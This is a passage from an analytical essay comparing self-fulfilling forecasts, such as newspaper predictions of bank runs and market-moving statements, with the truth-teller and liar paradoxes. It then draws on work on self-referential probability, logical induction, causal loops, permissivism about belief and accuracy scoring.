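The evidence is weaker against the claim that panics cause vulnerable banks to fail. In the example with slightly noisy information, an economist who could measure each bank's strength would predict every failure correctly, even though many of the failed banks would have survived if their depositors had waited. Published accounts could therefore predict failure very accurately even if many banks failed this way.

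Predicting bank failures accurately from the banks' accounts also doesn't show what an influential forecast would have done. It shows how banks fared with the news their depositors actually had. If a newspaper that everyone trusted had forecast calm for the weaker banks, some might have survived, while others had lost so much that they would have failed anyway. We can't tell from the accounts alone how many banks were in each group.

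Some economists look for bank failures that fundamentals don't explain. Calomiris and Mason did this for the Great Depression in a 2003 paper, which Arifovic and Jiang's working paper summarizes. Fundamentals accounted well for the risk of failure in the crises of late 1930, mid-1931 and late 1931, but in early 1933 the risk rose far more than fundamentals could explain. The unexplained rise may have come from panic or from weaknesses in the banks that the available figures did not capture.

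### Silicon Valley Bank and IndyMac

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, one of three American banks to fail that spring, along with Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags* ranks them among the four largest bank failures in the country's history. All three suffered massive runs before they failed, but *Bank Runs and Failures* points out that the banks that failed in March had also lost a great deal on long-term securities.

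Depositors who tell each other to withdraw have much the same effect as a newspaper that prints "run". Anyone who receives such a message learns that others have probably received it too, and has a reason to withdraw first. If such messages spread among a bank's depositors, they could turn a slow loss of confidence into a run within hours. This would explain why a bank failed on a particular day and not a month later.

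However, to show that the messages determined which of two possible outcomes occurred, we would need to know that Silicon Valley Bank could have carried on if its depositors had received reassuring messages instead. That depends on how large its losses were compared with its capital, and on how long depositors would have stayed reassured. A bank with similar losses but calmer depositors would be a useful comparison, provided the two banks did not differ in some other important way.

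An earlier run blamed on a published warning happened at IndyMac, a bank in California. On June 26, 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter that questioned whether the bank was viable, and it failed the following month. Arifovic and Jiang's working paper mentions that people blamed the letter for causing panic among depositors. But a letter declaring IndyMac sound might not have saved it, and a bank that attracts a warning like Schumer's probably already has problems.

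The working paper also mentions that during the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Federal Reserve told banks that its system for transferring funds was "fully operational". Many people credit this message with helping to preserve confidence. Because the Federal Reserve ran the system, banks had good reason to believe the message whatever they expected each other to do.

### Predictions that move markets

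Prices react to forecasts much faster than banks do, so examples are easier to find, but they are also easier to misinterpret. Suppose a popular investor announces that a company's shares are too cheap at $50, and followers buy them until the price reaches $55. A forecast that the price would rise has then come true, but if the investor forecast large profits, the higher price shows only that people believed the forecast. If the profits never come, the price may fall back to $50.

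The investor could perhaps have moved the price down just as easily by calling the shares too expensive. In that case, both short-term forecasts about the price would have been self-fulfilling. But a successful investor's announcement reflects research into the company, and followers may be reacting to what they think the investor has found out. To separate that reaction from the effect of the announcement itself, we would need to see the same investor make the opposite announcement about the same company on the same day.

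A prediction can also move a price in the expected direction and still turn out wrong. For example, the investor might predict poor returns from a certain type of fund, leading clients to withdraw their money and shares in the companies that run these funds to fall. With less money to invest, the managers would drop their least promising projects, and the average return on the rest would rise, contrary to the prediction. Someone who looked only at the share prices would wrongly call the prediction self-fulfilling.

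Government bonds provide some evidence that public statements can move markets in either direction. Arifovic and Jiang's working paper cites a study of political statements made between January 2009 and October 2011, during the European debt crisis. More positive words tended to reduce the extra interest that Greece, Ireland and Portugal paid compared with Germany, and more negative words tended to increase it. This comes closer to a test of opposite forecasts than a single announcement does. However, politicians may well have spoken more positively when there was good news to report, and a lower interest rate does not show that a debt crisis was averted.

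The best-known statement of that period came in 2012, when Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, said the Bank was ready to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Fehr and colleagues mention the widespread belief that these words ended speculation about a break-up of the euro area. They cite the case as an anecdote because systematic evidence of such effects outside the laboratory is scarce.

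Draghi's statement was also a promise from an institution with the means to intervene. If investors believed it, they had less to fear from holding the bonds of weaker countries even if other investors sold. The promise would then have worked like deposit insurance, leaving calm as the only self-fulfilling forecast. On this reading, Draghi changed the reaction map instead of selecting one of its two fixed points, though the calm that followed is consistent with both explanations.

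A longer record of prices would not necessarily help us tell whether fundamentals or sunspots drive them. When nobody can predict the next price change from earlier ones, economists often take this as a sign of an efficient market, in which prices reflect fundamentals. Fehr and colleagues cite a 2015 paper in which Benhabib and Wang show that prices driven by sunspots can also be unpredictable in this way.

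## How far a self-fulfilling forecast resembles the truth-teller

Some forecasts are about sentences that are a kind of truth-teller. Suppose the town's newspaper prints a probability for the sentence "The probability that this newspaper prints for this sentence is at least 50 percent." Printing 100 percent makes the sentence true and printing 0 percent makes it false, so either forecast is accurate. Any other figure is wrong. For example, printing 70 percent makes the sentence certain to be true, so 70 percent is too low.

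The reaction map is f(p) = 1 when p is at least 0.5 and f(p) = 0 when p is lower, so its fixed points are 0 and 1. The printed figure makes the sentence true or false through the sentence's meaning alone, even if nobody reads the newspaper.

Adding "not" turns the sentence into "The probability that this newspaper prints for this sentence is not at least 50 percent." This sentence is false if the newspaper prints 50 percent or more and true if it prints less. The reaction map therefore has no fixed point, and any figure the newspaper prints is wrong.

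### The same map from meanings and from causes

In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) studies such sentences with a person's credence in place of the printed figure, and calls them the *probabilistic truthteller* and the *probabilistic liar*. A formal language contains both if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a predicate for "has a probability of at least 1/2". They can also arise by accident from ordinary facts, as with Kripke's sentence on the blackboard. For example, if a candidate for prime minister says they have little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today, and then wins, the remark was partly about itself.

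Some everyday situations have the same reaction maps as the probabilistic truthteller and the probabilistic liar. The truthteller's map fits an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Carr, in which a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that only self-doubt can prevent them from doing a handstand. The student will succeed if their credence that they will is at least 1/2, and will fail otherwise. The liar's map fits another example, adapted from Greaves, in which an insecure boss will promote Alice only if she is less than 50 percent confident of getting the promotion, and Alice can't hide how confident she is.

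Campbell-Moore (2021), in *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, gives three examples that share Alice's map. The first is a sentence about the reader's own credence in it. The second is a traveler who will forget their passport if they are confident of remembering it, and will otherwise worry and remember it. The third is a hopeless navigator at a crossroads, whose confidence that the hotel is to the left is evidence that it is to the right. The credence affects the answer through the sentence's meaning in the first example and causally in the second, but it is only evidence in the third. The chapter's analysis takes the map as given and applies equally to all three.

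A self-fulfilling forecast still differs from the truth-teller in what people can doubt. Egan and Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in Alice's position should not believe that her promotion depends on her confidence in this way. Campbell-Moore's thesis points out that this solution doesn't work for the probabilistic liar, because the dependence follows from arithmetic. Similarly, the yoga student could decide that the teacher is wrong about handstands, but nobody who understands the probabilistic truthteller can doubt that its truth depends on its probability.

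### A range of probabilities

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, extends Kripke's construction, in which a learner assigns truth values step by step, to sentences about probability. The learner now considers several ways things might be, known as possible worlds, each with a probability. At every step, a sentence may be true in some worlds, false in others and still without a value in the rest. The learner evaluates "The probability of X is at least r" as follows:

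- It is true if the worlds where X is already true have a total probability of at least r.
- It is false if the worlds where X is already false have a total probability of more than 1 − r, because X can then no longer reach r.
- Otherwise it has no value yet.

Suppose three worlds are equally likely, and X is true in one, false in another and has no truth value in the third. The probability of X is then anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. The learner can call "The probability of X is at least 0.3" true and "The probability of X is at least 0.7" false, but has to leave "The probability of X is at least 0.5" open.

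A grounded sentence eventually gets a truth value in every world, so it ends up with a single probability. The probabilistic truthteller never gets a truth value in any world. To call it true, the learner would need worlds with a total probability of at least 1/2 in which it was already true, and at the start there are none. For a similar reason, the learner can't call it false, so the range of its possible probabilities never narrows from 0 to 1. The probabilistic liar ends up with the same range. As with the original sentences, the two differ only if the learner starts with an opinion. A learner who starts by calling the probabilistic truthteller true in every world, or false in every world, never has to change this, but a learner who starts with either opinion about the probabilistic liar has to reverse it at the next step.

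Ordinary facts can narrow the range. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 percent, and consider the sentence "It will rain tomorrow, or the probability of this sentence is at least 1/2". The learner calls the sentence true in the rainy worlds, so its probability is at least 0.3. That doesn't settle whether its probability is at least 1/2, so the sentence still has no truth value in the dry worlds, and its probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

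If the chance of rain is 60 percent, the rainy worlds alone make the second half true. The sentence is then also true in the dry worlds, so its probability is 1.

The reaction map gives matching results. With a 30 percent chance of rain, any forecast below 0.5 gives the sentence a probability of 0.3 and any other forecast gives it a probability of 1, so 0.3 and 1 are both self-fulfilling. With a 60 percent chance of rain, only 1 is self-fulfilling. Diamond's bank is similar. Of its hundred depositors, 25 are impatient and withdraw whatever the forecast, but they are few enough that either a forecast of calm or a forecast of a run would be accurate. If 60 needed their money early under the same contract, the patient depositors would do better to withdraw too, and only the forecast of a run would be accurate.

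### Prices for self-referential sentences

A computer program designed to assign each sentence a single probability can't assign a range of probabilities instead. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed such a program in *Logical Induction* (2016) to handle uncertainty about mathematics, such as the value of a distant digit of π that nobody has calculated. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and improves these probabilities day by day.

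Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Roughly, a *logical inductor* is a sequence of such prices from which no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

The program handles liar-like sentences well. One example is a series of sentences, one for each day, of the form "The price of this sentence today is below 80 cents." If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents. It ends up so close that traders can't tell which side it is on, and to them it looks 80 percent likely to be below.

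Suppose a share pays $1 if the sentence "The price of this sentence today is at least 50 cents" is true and nothing if it is false, where the sentence's price is the price of the share. If the price is $1, the sentence is true and the share pays $1. If the price is zero, the sentence is false and the share pays nothing. Nobody can profit by trading at either price, so a logical inductor may settle on either one. Similarly, if a share's payoff depends on its own price through a curve like the bank-run map, the price has to approach a fixed point of the curve, but the definition of a logical inductor doesn't determine which one.

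Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem, as Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani did for public predictions, to prove that some set of prices leaves the traders almost no profit. Their program still has to output one such set, so it goes through a list of possible sets and takes the first that qualifies. Its answer can depend on the order of the list and on how much weight it gives to different trading strategies. Changing these details could produce an equally good logical inductor that gives the opposite answer about a truth-teller.

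The details then determine which of several self-fulfilling forecasts a predictor issues. Anything that does this is a *selection rule*, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose.

### Why probabilities help only with the liar

In Greaves's original version of the promotion example, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will be promoted, so a credence of 0.5 is accurate. Greaves also discusses a person about to leap across a chasm, whose chance of success equals their credence that they will succeed. The function from credence to chance is then the identity map, so every credence is accurate.

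If credences and chances could only be 0 or 1, Alice would have no accurate credence and the leaper would have two. When they can take any value from 0 to 1, Alice has exactly one and the leaper has infinitely many.

For Alice, this works only if her chance of promotion changes gradually. If her boss's decision switches abruptly when her credence reaches 0.5, she still has no accurate credence. The table compares this case with one in which her chance of promotion falls steadily from 1 to 0 as her credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The yoga student's chance of success rises steadily over the same range.

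| | Only 0 and 1 allowed | All probabilities allowed, abrupt switch at 0.5 | All probabilities allowed, gradual change around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate credences for Alice | None | None | 0.5 |
| Accurate credences for the yoga student | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |

As with Billon's third truth value, having more values available makes it easier to find an acceptable one. This helps with the liar, which had no acceptable value, but not with the truth-teller, which already had too many.

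### The correspondence item by item

The table sets the theory of truth beside the theory of forecasts.

| Truth | Forecasts | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The T-schema, used to turn a supposed truth value into a resulting one | The reaction map | Exactly, in form |
| The liar | A forecast that is self-defeating whichever value the forecaster chooses | Exactly, in form |
| The truth-teller | A forecast with several self-fulfilling values | Exactly, in form |
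| A grounded sentence | A forecast that the fundamentals settle | Closely |
| Revising a first hypothesis | Repeatedly correcting a first forecast | Closely, though the forecast may take many corrections to settle |
| A truth value that somebody stipulates | A sunspot | Loosely |
| Having no truth value | Silence or an imprecise forecast | Poorly |

Philosophers have already made some of these comparisons. Campbell-Moore's 2021 chapter compares revising a supposed truth value with revising a credence, and the thesis calls the handstand case closely related to the truth-teller. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) counts "This sentence is probably true" among the truth-teller sentences of probabilistic logic. These comparisons are about sentences and credences, so extending them to fundamentals, sunspots and newspapers has to rest on the definitions of the terms, not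 on these writers' authority.

As for the row on grounded sentences, the repeated reasoning behind Guesnerie's result is much like that of Kripke's learner, since it starts with the whole range of forecasts and narrows it step by step. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, it leaves only 0.375, so the fundamentals settle that forecast. With the bank-run map, the range stops shrinking at 0.1–0.9, so the fundamentals rule out a 5 percent chance of a run but don't settle whether the chance is at least 50 percent.

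With f(p) = 1 − p, the range never shrinks, although 0.5 is the only self-fulfilling forecast. This resembles "This sentence is true or it is not true", which is ungrounded although its function has only one fixed point. So a forecast can have exactly one self-fulfilling value even if the fundamentals don't determine it in this step-by-step way.

Stipulated truth values are only loosely like sunspots, because people have an incentive to follow a sunspot when they expect others to follow it. If depositors all expect a run whenever the mayor's coin lands heads, any patient depositor who ignores the coin loses money. If logicians agreed to call all truth-tellers true, a logician who called them false would face no similar loss.

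The comparison also depends on which function's fixed points we count. For a person wondering about tomorrow's rain, Campbell-Moore's chapter uses a function that returns every credence unchanged, just as for the leap across the chasm. The function describes how a person should revise a credence after reflecting on having it, and having a credence about rain provides no new evidence about rain. The reaction map for rain, however, is flat. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, it is 30 percent whatever anyone believes, so only one forecast is accurate. A person can therefore reflect on a credence about rain, keep it, and still be wrong, which cannot happen with the leap.

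### Causes, time and a copied Shakespeare

The truth-teller causes nothing, whereas a forecast works by causing other events, which takes time. The newspaper appears on Friday, the depositors read it, and the queue forms on Monday, so the sequence is not circular.

Rennick (2021), in a paper also called *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes such simple chains from causal loops. In one story, the fortune teller Aunt Wu tells a man that he will be wearing red shoes on the day he meets his true love, so he wears red shoes every day. This is a simple chain because his shoes don't affect her prediction. In an example of a loop, Joakim puts on a black kimono because the Delphic Oracle has texted him that he will wear it, and she knew this because he was going to wear it.

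The newspaper's forecast is like Aunt Wu's in that the later run does not cause it; the circularity is in the editor's reasoning. Aiming for accuracy gives the editor no reason to prefer either forecast, just as the T-schema gives us no reason to call the truth-teller true rather than false. Something else, such as the first draft, a habit or a coin toss, must settle the choice. That factor is part of an ordinary chain of causes, so the run has a complete causal explanation even though aiming for accuracy could not determine which forecast to publish.

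In *Paradoxes and Hypodoxes of Time Travel*, Eldridge-Smith (2007) discusses a case in which the causes do go in a circle. A time traveler visits Shakespeare, a struggling writer, and leaves behind a copy of his complete works. Shakespeare copies out the plays word for word and becomes famous, which is why the book exists for the traveler to bring. The story is consistent, but nobody composed the plays, and different plays could have gone around the same loop without contradiction.

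Eldridge-Smith calls this a hypodox and compares it with the truth-teller. Tracing the words' origin leads back to the starting point, as does trying to work out whether the truth-teller is true. A time traveler who kills his grandmother before she has children is the counterpart of the liar, because he prevents an event that his birth requires.

The Shakespeare story falls between the newspaper's forecast and the truth-teller. Its events cause one another, as the forecast and the run do, but there is no editor outside the loop whose choice could explain its content. The philosopher David Lewis observed, in a passage Rennick quotes, that a causal loop as a whole may have no cause even though every event in it has one. An editor who could see next week's newspaper would be in a loop like this. The editor would read about a run, print "run" and cause the run, but could just as consistently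 have read about a quiet week.

Eldridge-Smith admits some differences. A statement is grounded if other statements are enough to settle its truth value, but it is less clear what would ground an ordinary chain of causes, except perhaps the Big Bang. He also thinks philosophers treat the two kinds of hypodox inconsistently. Many say the truth-teller is neither true nor false, but it would make no sense to say that a loop in time is neither possible nor impossible.

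This last comparison doesn't quite work. Calling the loop possible is like calling the truth-teller consistent, which hardly anyone denies. The truth-teller's truth value corresponds to whether the loop actually happens. It seems hard to say that a loop neither happens nor fails to happen, so there is an asymmetry, but it is between sentences and events rather than in how philosophers treat them.

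### What the event settles, and when

When the week is over, the forecast has an ordinary truth value. "There was a run on the bank" is then as grounded as "Snow is white" and, unlike the truth-teller, can be checked by observation.

The forecast "There will be a run" is about the bank, not about itself. By the T-schema, it is true if and only if there will be a run. Someone who believes that facts about the future already exist could therefore say that whichever forecast the newspaper is going to print already has a truth value, and so was never ungrounded.

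But this fact can't help the editor choose a forecast, because it depends on which one the editor prints. Only facts that hold whichever forecast appears could guide the choice, such as the bank's assets and how the depositors would respond to each forecast, and these facts are compatible with two answers. The forecast is therefore ungrounded only relative to the facts that hold before publication and independently of it, whereas the truth-teller is ungrounded relative to all the facts.

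The comparison with the truth-teller is close for the editor on Thursday night, but it is of little use to a historian writing a year later, because by then there is a fact about what happened and even about why the editor chose as they did.

### Fewer options and a ranking

Self-fulfilling forecasts are less arbitrary than the truth-teller, but only in degree. Nothing rules out either truth value for the truth-teller, while facts about depositors leave only three accurate forecasts between 0 and 100 percent on the bank-run map. Facts about the weather likewise left just two acceptable values, 0.3 and 1, for the sentence about rain and its own probability. In both the bank and rain examples, the facts do not determine which of the remaining values to accept.

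A more important difference is that new evidence could always correct the claim that a forecast has several self-fulfilling values, whereas a logician who studies the truth-teller already knows everything that could be relevant. An economist who finds two self-fulfilling forecasts for a bank may have overlooked, for example, that the depositors have slightly different information about the bank's strength, in which case the second forecast may disappear.

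The truth-teller's two possible truth values have no ranking, and stability gives self-fulfilling forecasts at most a partial one. On the bank-run map, repeated correction leads away from 0.6 and toward 0.1 or 0.9, which seems to count against 0.6. But that still leaves two forecasts, and a run is nine times as likely under one as under the other. An editor whose first draft is a random number is more likely to end up at 0.1, because every first draft below 0.6 leads there, but that doesn't make 0.1 more accurate than 0.9.

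Stable forecasts aren't even necessarily the most accurate after a small mistake, such as a printer's error that adds one percentage point to the figure.

| Intended forecast | Printed forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 10.4% | 0.6 |
| 60% | 61% | 61.2% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 91% | 90.6% | 0.4 |

A misprint causes the least error in the unstable forecast, 0.6, because the chance of a run there shifts in the same direction and by slightly more than the forecast. Near 0.1, the chance changes little, so most of the misprint remains as error. Stability therefore matters to an editor who corrects drafts, but an editor who solves the equation has no accuracy-related reason to avoid 0.6.

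Theories of truth can also rank their fixed points. Kripke's least fixed point stands out because it gives no sentence a truth value without grounds. If we choose it, we leave the truth-teller without a value, and it is hard to see how the newspaper could do the same with the bank.

### Silence and imprecise forecasts

The most obvious way for the editor to imitate Kripke's learner is to print no forecast, which avoids an arbitrary choice between two accurate ones. But the bank will still fail or survive depending on what the depositors do. If they are used to a forecast every Friday, a blank space may alarm them and cause a run. The learner, by contrast, doesn't make the truth-teller true or false by declining to give it a value.

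The editor could instead print a range, such as "The chance of a run is between 10 and 90 percent." This comes closer to the ranges in Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper and covers all three self-fulfilling forecasts on the bank-run map. But that map applies only to single figures, so we can't use it to predict how people would respond to a range. Depositors who fear the worst might read it as "90 percent", and others as "50 percent". The chance of a run would then be some definite number, possibly one outside the range, so an imprecise forecast can be wrong, unlike a missing truth value.

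People who hold beliefs have a similar option. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should respond to the probabilistic liar by suspending judgment. Bowen treats this as a definite attitude, to be represented by imprecise credences. But it leads to a *revenge problem*, in which a new sentence about the proposed solution causes the original trouble again. Here the new sentence is about suspended judgment itself, and Bowen considers whether a person could respond by having no determinate attitude at all.

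A newspaper can decline to make a forecast, but there is always a definite answer to what it printed. Suppose the mayor closes the bridge if and only if the newspaper has not forecast that it will probably close. The forecast "It will probably close" keeps the bridge open, and the forecast "It will probably stay open" closes it. An editor who prints nothing avoids making a false forecast, but the bridge still closes. Similarly, someone who says that the liar sentence is neither true nor false has to admit that it is not true, which is what the sentence states.

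Campbell-Moore's thesis represents an imprecise opinion as a set of probabilities and revises each one separately. The set is stable if the revised probabilities form the same set. For the probabilistic liar, the only stable set is {0, 1}, because revision turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. For the handstand, the stable sets are {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. These correspond to false, true and no value, the three options that Kripke's fixed points allow for the truth-teller.

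The set {0, 1} means something different in the two cases, however. Campbell-Moore points out that for the probabilistic liar, we can't say that one member is the right probability and we just don't know which, since each member recommends the other. For the handstand, each member recommends itself, so this reading makes sense. The set then describes a student who has not yet become confident or given up, much like an editor who has not yet decided what to print. But a student who tries the handstand in this state will still either manage it or fall over.

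## Whether evidence or accuracy can settle which forecast to give

An editor forecasting tomorrow's rain would look at the evidence and print whatever chance it supported. An editor forecasting a bank run also has evidence, about the bank's books and how depositors respond to the news. But that evidence supports a 10 percent chance of a run if the newspaper prints "10 percent", and a 90 percent chance if it prints "90 percent".

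### A jumper who would be right at any credence

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gave a simple version of the problem in 2013, in which someone is about to leap across a chasm. The jumper's chance of success equals their credence that they will succeed, and the jumper knows this.

It is hard to say which credence the jumper's evidence supports. Measuring the chasm wouldn't help, because the chance depends only on the credence. If the jumper is already 80 percent confident, that confidence is excellent evidence for 80 percent. But a jumper who hasn't formed a credence knows only what the chance would be given each one, and has no evidence about which one they will form.

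Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, traces the difficulty to the way we usually reason, which is to follow our evidence toward a fact that doesn't depend on what we conclude. If the belief creates the fact, there is no fact yet for the evidence to be about. Someone who already holds a self-fulfilling belief, and knows it is self-fulfilling, can have very good evidence for it, but the puzzle arises for someone who is still deciding what to believe.

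The jumper might try to be neutral by treating every credence as equally likely and taking the average, 50 percent. That would be accurate, but so would any other figure. On the bank-run map, the same method gives an inaccurate forecast. The average of the three self-fulfilling forecasts (10, 60 and 90 percent) is 53.3 percent, but if the newspaper printed that, the chance of a run would be 51.7 percent.

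### Two permitted beliefs on the same evidence

Cases like this have become part of a wider dispute in philosophy. According to the *Uniqueness thesis*, a body of evidence makes at most one attitude toward a proposition rational. *Permissivists* think that evidence sometimes allows more than one. Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, count more than 80 papers on permissivism since their teacher Roger White wrote about it in 2005, and the three still disagree with one another.

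Most of the dispute over Uniqueness is about disagreements between people, such as two jurors who hear the same testimony and reach opposite verdicts. A defender of Uniqueness can reply that one juror made a subtle mistake, or that the jurors had different background knowledge. Neither reply works for self-fulfilling beliefs, because a single person can face a choice between such beliefs without having made a mistake.

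Ross (2021), in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, quotes an example from Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum. God appears to you and convinces you of her powers. She says that if you believe it will rain in Canberra tomorrow, she will make it rain there, and if you believe it won't, she will keep it dry. She doesn't tell you what will happen if you suspend judgment. The argument against Uniqueness then goes as follows.

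1. You know that if you believe it will rain, your belief will be true.
2. You know that if you believe it will stay dry, that belief will be true.
3. If you know that a belief would be true if you held it, you may rationally hold it.
4. So you may rationally believe that it will rain, and you may rationally believe that it will stay dry.
5. You have the same evidence in both cases, so that evidence permits more than one attitude.

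The story guarantees the first two steps, so a critic has to attack the third or the fifth.

Raleigh, in *Another Argument against Uniqueness*, defends a version of step 3 with two conditions. The first is that you can base the belief on your knowledge that it would be true, which excludes lucky guesses. The second is that you have no misleading evidence about your own reasoning, such as a trusted expert falsely telling you that this kind of knowledge is no basis for a belief. Raleigh also extends the principle to degrees of belief. On the bank-run map, the extended principle would presumably permit credences of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, if the editor's credence always became the printed forecast.

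Raleigh's own example is an android that has just been switched on and whose beliefs are all innate. It knows this, so it can rationally disbelieve the proposition "I have at least one belief that is not innate." But it also knows that forming a new belief in that proposition would make the proposition true. This follows from what the proposition means, as with the probabilistic truthteller, so the example needs no divine intervention.

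Defenders of Uniqueness can say that when the reasons on both sides are equal, the only rational attitude is to suspend judgment. This is plausible in ordinary cases. If two of your friends own identical cars and one of the cars pulls into your driveway, you shouldn't believe that it is one friend rather than the other until you see the driver. Jonathan Drake's *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth* (2017) tests the rule on the case of Ian, who will survive a life-threatening illness if he believes he will and die if he believes he won't. His quality of life after surviving would be so poor that he is torn about whether he wants to survive, so his wishes don't push him toward either belief. Under the rule, Ian should suspend judgment, but Drake objects that this is the only attitude that doesn't guarantee him a true belief. It would be strange if a norm that is supposed to serve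 the truth required him to give up a guaranteed true belief.

Step 3 still has critics. Marxen, in *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, considers a similar principle alongside another that many philosophers accept: if it is rational to believe a claim, it is also rational to believe that either that claim or some other is true. Step 3 and this second principle can together permit a false belief. Suppose God promises rain to anyone who believes that it will rain, but dry weather to anyone who believes only that it will rain or snow. Step 3 permits the belief in rain, and the second principle then permits the weaker belief, but anyone who held only the weaker belief would be wrong. At least one of the principles probably needs a qualification.

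Step 5 seems more vulnerable to me than it first looks

You gain evidence by choosing what to believe. Once you believe that it will rain, you can notice that you believe it, which is new evidence for rain. A defender of Uniqueness can therefore say that the evidence requires you to suspend judgment at first, and requires the belief in rain once you have it, so that only one attitude is rational at any given time. This is consistent, but it has the odd result that if you break the rule by forming a belief when you should suspend judgment, your belief is impeccable as soon as you have it.

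### A game with two stable answers

The philosopher Andrew Reisner has used a similar case against *evidentialism*, the view that all reasons for belief come from evidence. The seminar handout *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017) sets out the case and several objections to it. A computer reads a player's beliefs and then displays a number. If the player believes that a particular number n will appear, the computer displays n/2 + 1 when n is zero or more, and n/2 − 1 when n is negative. In all other cases it displays 16.

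A player who expects 16 will therefore see 9, and one who expects 9 will see 5.5. Only 2 and −2 appear when the player expects them. Reisner argues that the player has no evidence about which number will appear, because they have no evidence about what they will believe. Yet it seems reasonable to expect 2 or to expect −2, and unreasonable to expect any other number, so some reasons for belief must come from something other than evidence.

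One objection in the handout is that the player can be right without choosing between the two numbers. If they believe only that an even number will appear, the computer displays 16, which makes the belief true. The editor has no guarantee that an imprecise forecast would be right.

Even if Reisner is right, these extra reasons only exclude the numbers that would prove wrong, so the player still has no reason to prefer 2 to −2. In *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, Tal and Silva similarly describe the apparent dilemma in self-fulfilling cases as a lack of reason to hold any one belief over another.

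### Facts that do not depend on the believer

Muralidharan (2021), in *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*, rejects the argument against Uniqueness for a different reason. On this view, epistemic rationality, the kind concerned with truth and evidence, is about tracking truths that don't depend on the mind, not just about having true beliefs. It therefore doesn't govern self-fulfilling beliefs, so they can't be counterexamples to Uniqueness, which is a thesis about epistemic rationality. Muralidharan argues that forming a self-fulfilling belief feels different from forming an ordinary one, follows different norms, and relates differently to the evidence.

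To apply this to the newspaper, we have to decide whose mind is relevant. A bank run always depends on the depositors' minds. If rational belief could track only facts that depend on nobody's mind, it could not track bank runs, elections, prices or fashions. The sensible reading is that the fact must not depend on the believer's own attitude.

On that reading, a depositor who has read the forecast "run", and knows that the others have read and trust it, has good evidence of a run, because one person among a hundred has almost no effect on whether the bank fails. All hundred can reason this way and be right, even though together they cause the run.

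The editor's position is more complicated, because believing a forecast and publishing it are different acts. The editor's private opinion does not affect the bank. Before publication, the editor can believe that a run would follow one forecast and not the other, and whether these beliefs are true depends on facts about the depositors, not on what the editor thinks. After publication, the editor can believe, again on good evidence, that the outcome produced by the printed forecast will occur. Only the decision about what to print lacks evidence to guide it, and that is a decision about what to do, not what to believe. Muralidharan's objection therefore protects Uniqueness as a thesis about the editor's beliefs but leaves the choice of forecast open.

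This separation disappears if a computer program publishes its own credences automatically, because forming a credence and publishing a forecast are then the same event. The program is then in the jumper's position, except that its credence affects the outcome through other people.

Ross accepts that the Canberra case is a counterexample and restricts Uniqueness to attitudes whose accuracy does not depend on whether the person comes to hold them. Ross considers this a small concession because people are drawn to Uniqueness by not wanting rational beliefs to be arbitrary, and the arbitrariness in the Canberra case is not the kind that worries them. That seems right for a believer who doesn't care about the weather in Canberra. It is less reassuring for a town whose bank depends on which forecast is given, though this is hardly an objection to the restricted thesis, which excludes such cases.

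Antill proposes choosing the belief that would be best if true. On this view, a teacher whose expectations affect her students' results ought to expect them to do well, because doing well would improve their lives. Antill distinguishes such *optimistic* reasons, which concern the value of what we believe, from *pragmatic* reasons, which concern the value of having the belief. If someone bribed the editor to believe that the bank was safe, the bribe would be a pragmatic reason for the belief, while the fact that the town would keep its bank is an optimistic one.

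Antill holds that optimistic reasons can also be epistemic reasons, since they are a reliable way to work out what is true when the believer decides what will be true. Whether or not we call them epistemic, using them requires the editor to judge which outcome would be better, and evidence about how depositors respond can't settle that.

### Which honest forecast scores best

If the evidence allows several forecasts, the editor might choose the one with the best expected accuracy. The *quadratic score* is a convenient measure of accuracy. With two possible outcomes, it equals 1 minus twice the Brier penalty. A forecaster who is certain and right gets 1, one who is certain and wrong gets −1, and one who says "50 percent" gets 0.5 either way.

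A self-fulfilling forecast of p has an expected score of p² + (1 − p)². The jumper would therefore expect a score of 0.5 with a credence of 50 percent, and a perfect score of 1 with a credence of 0 or 100 percent. Being certain maximizes expected accuracy, but this gives the jumper no reason to be certain of success rather than failure.

The bank-run map and the quadratic score both appear in Oesterheld and colleagues, but the scores that follow for the bank are our own calculations. The self-fulfilling forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent have these expected scores:

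- For 10 percent, 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.
- For 60 percent, 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- For 90 percent, 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

An honest editor who wanted the highest score would avoid 60 percent, but would have no preference between a forecast that probably saves the bank and one that probably destroys it.

A small change in the depositors' behavior breaks the tie. If the highest self-fulfilling forecast were 95 percent instead of 90, its expected score would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and the editor would score best by forecasting the run. If instead the lowest were 5 percent rather than 10, forecasting calm would have that same expected score and be the better choice. The expected score is higher for whichever outcome is easier to predict, whether or not the bank survives.

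### Why the best report is usually inaccurate

So far the editor has chosen only among accurate forecasts. If the editor just wants the highest expected score, an inaccurate forecast can do better. On the original map, the best forecast by this measure is that a run is certain.

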